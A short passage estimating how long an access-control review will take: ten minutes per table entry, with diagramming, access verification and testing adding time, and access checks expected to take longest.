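Assuming each entry takes ten minutes to discuss, the original table takes just under seven hours and the 26 new entries take a little over four. Drawing the diagram, finding out who really has access and testing the results would take more time. Checking access will probably take longest, because the answers are spread among the people who run the machines, manage the suppliers and set the permissions.
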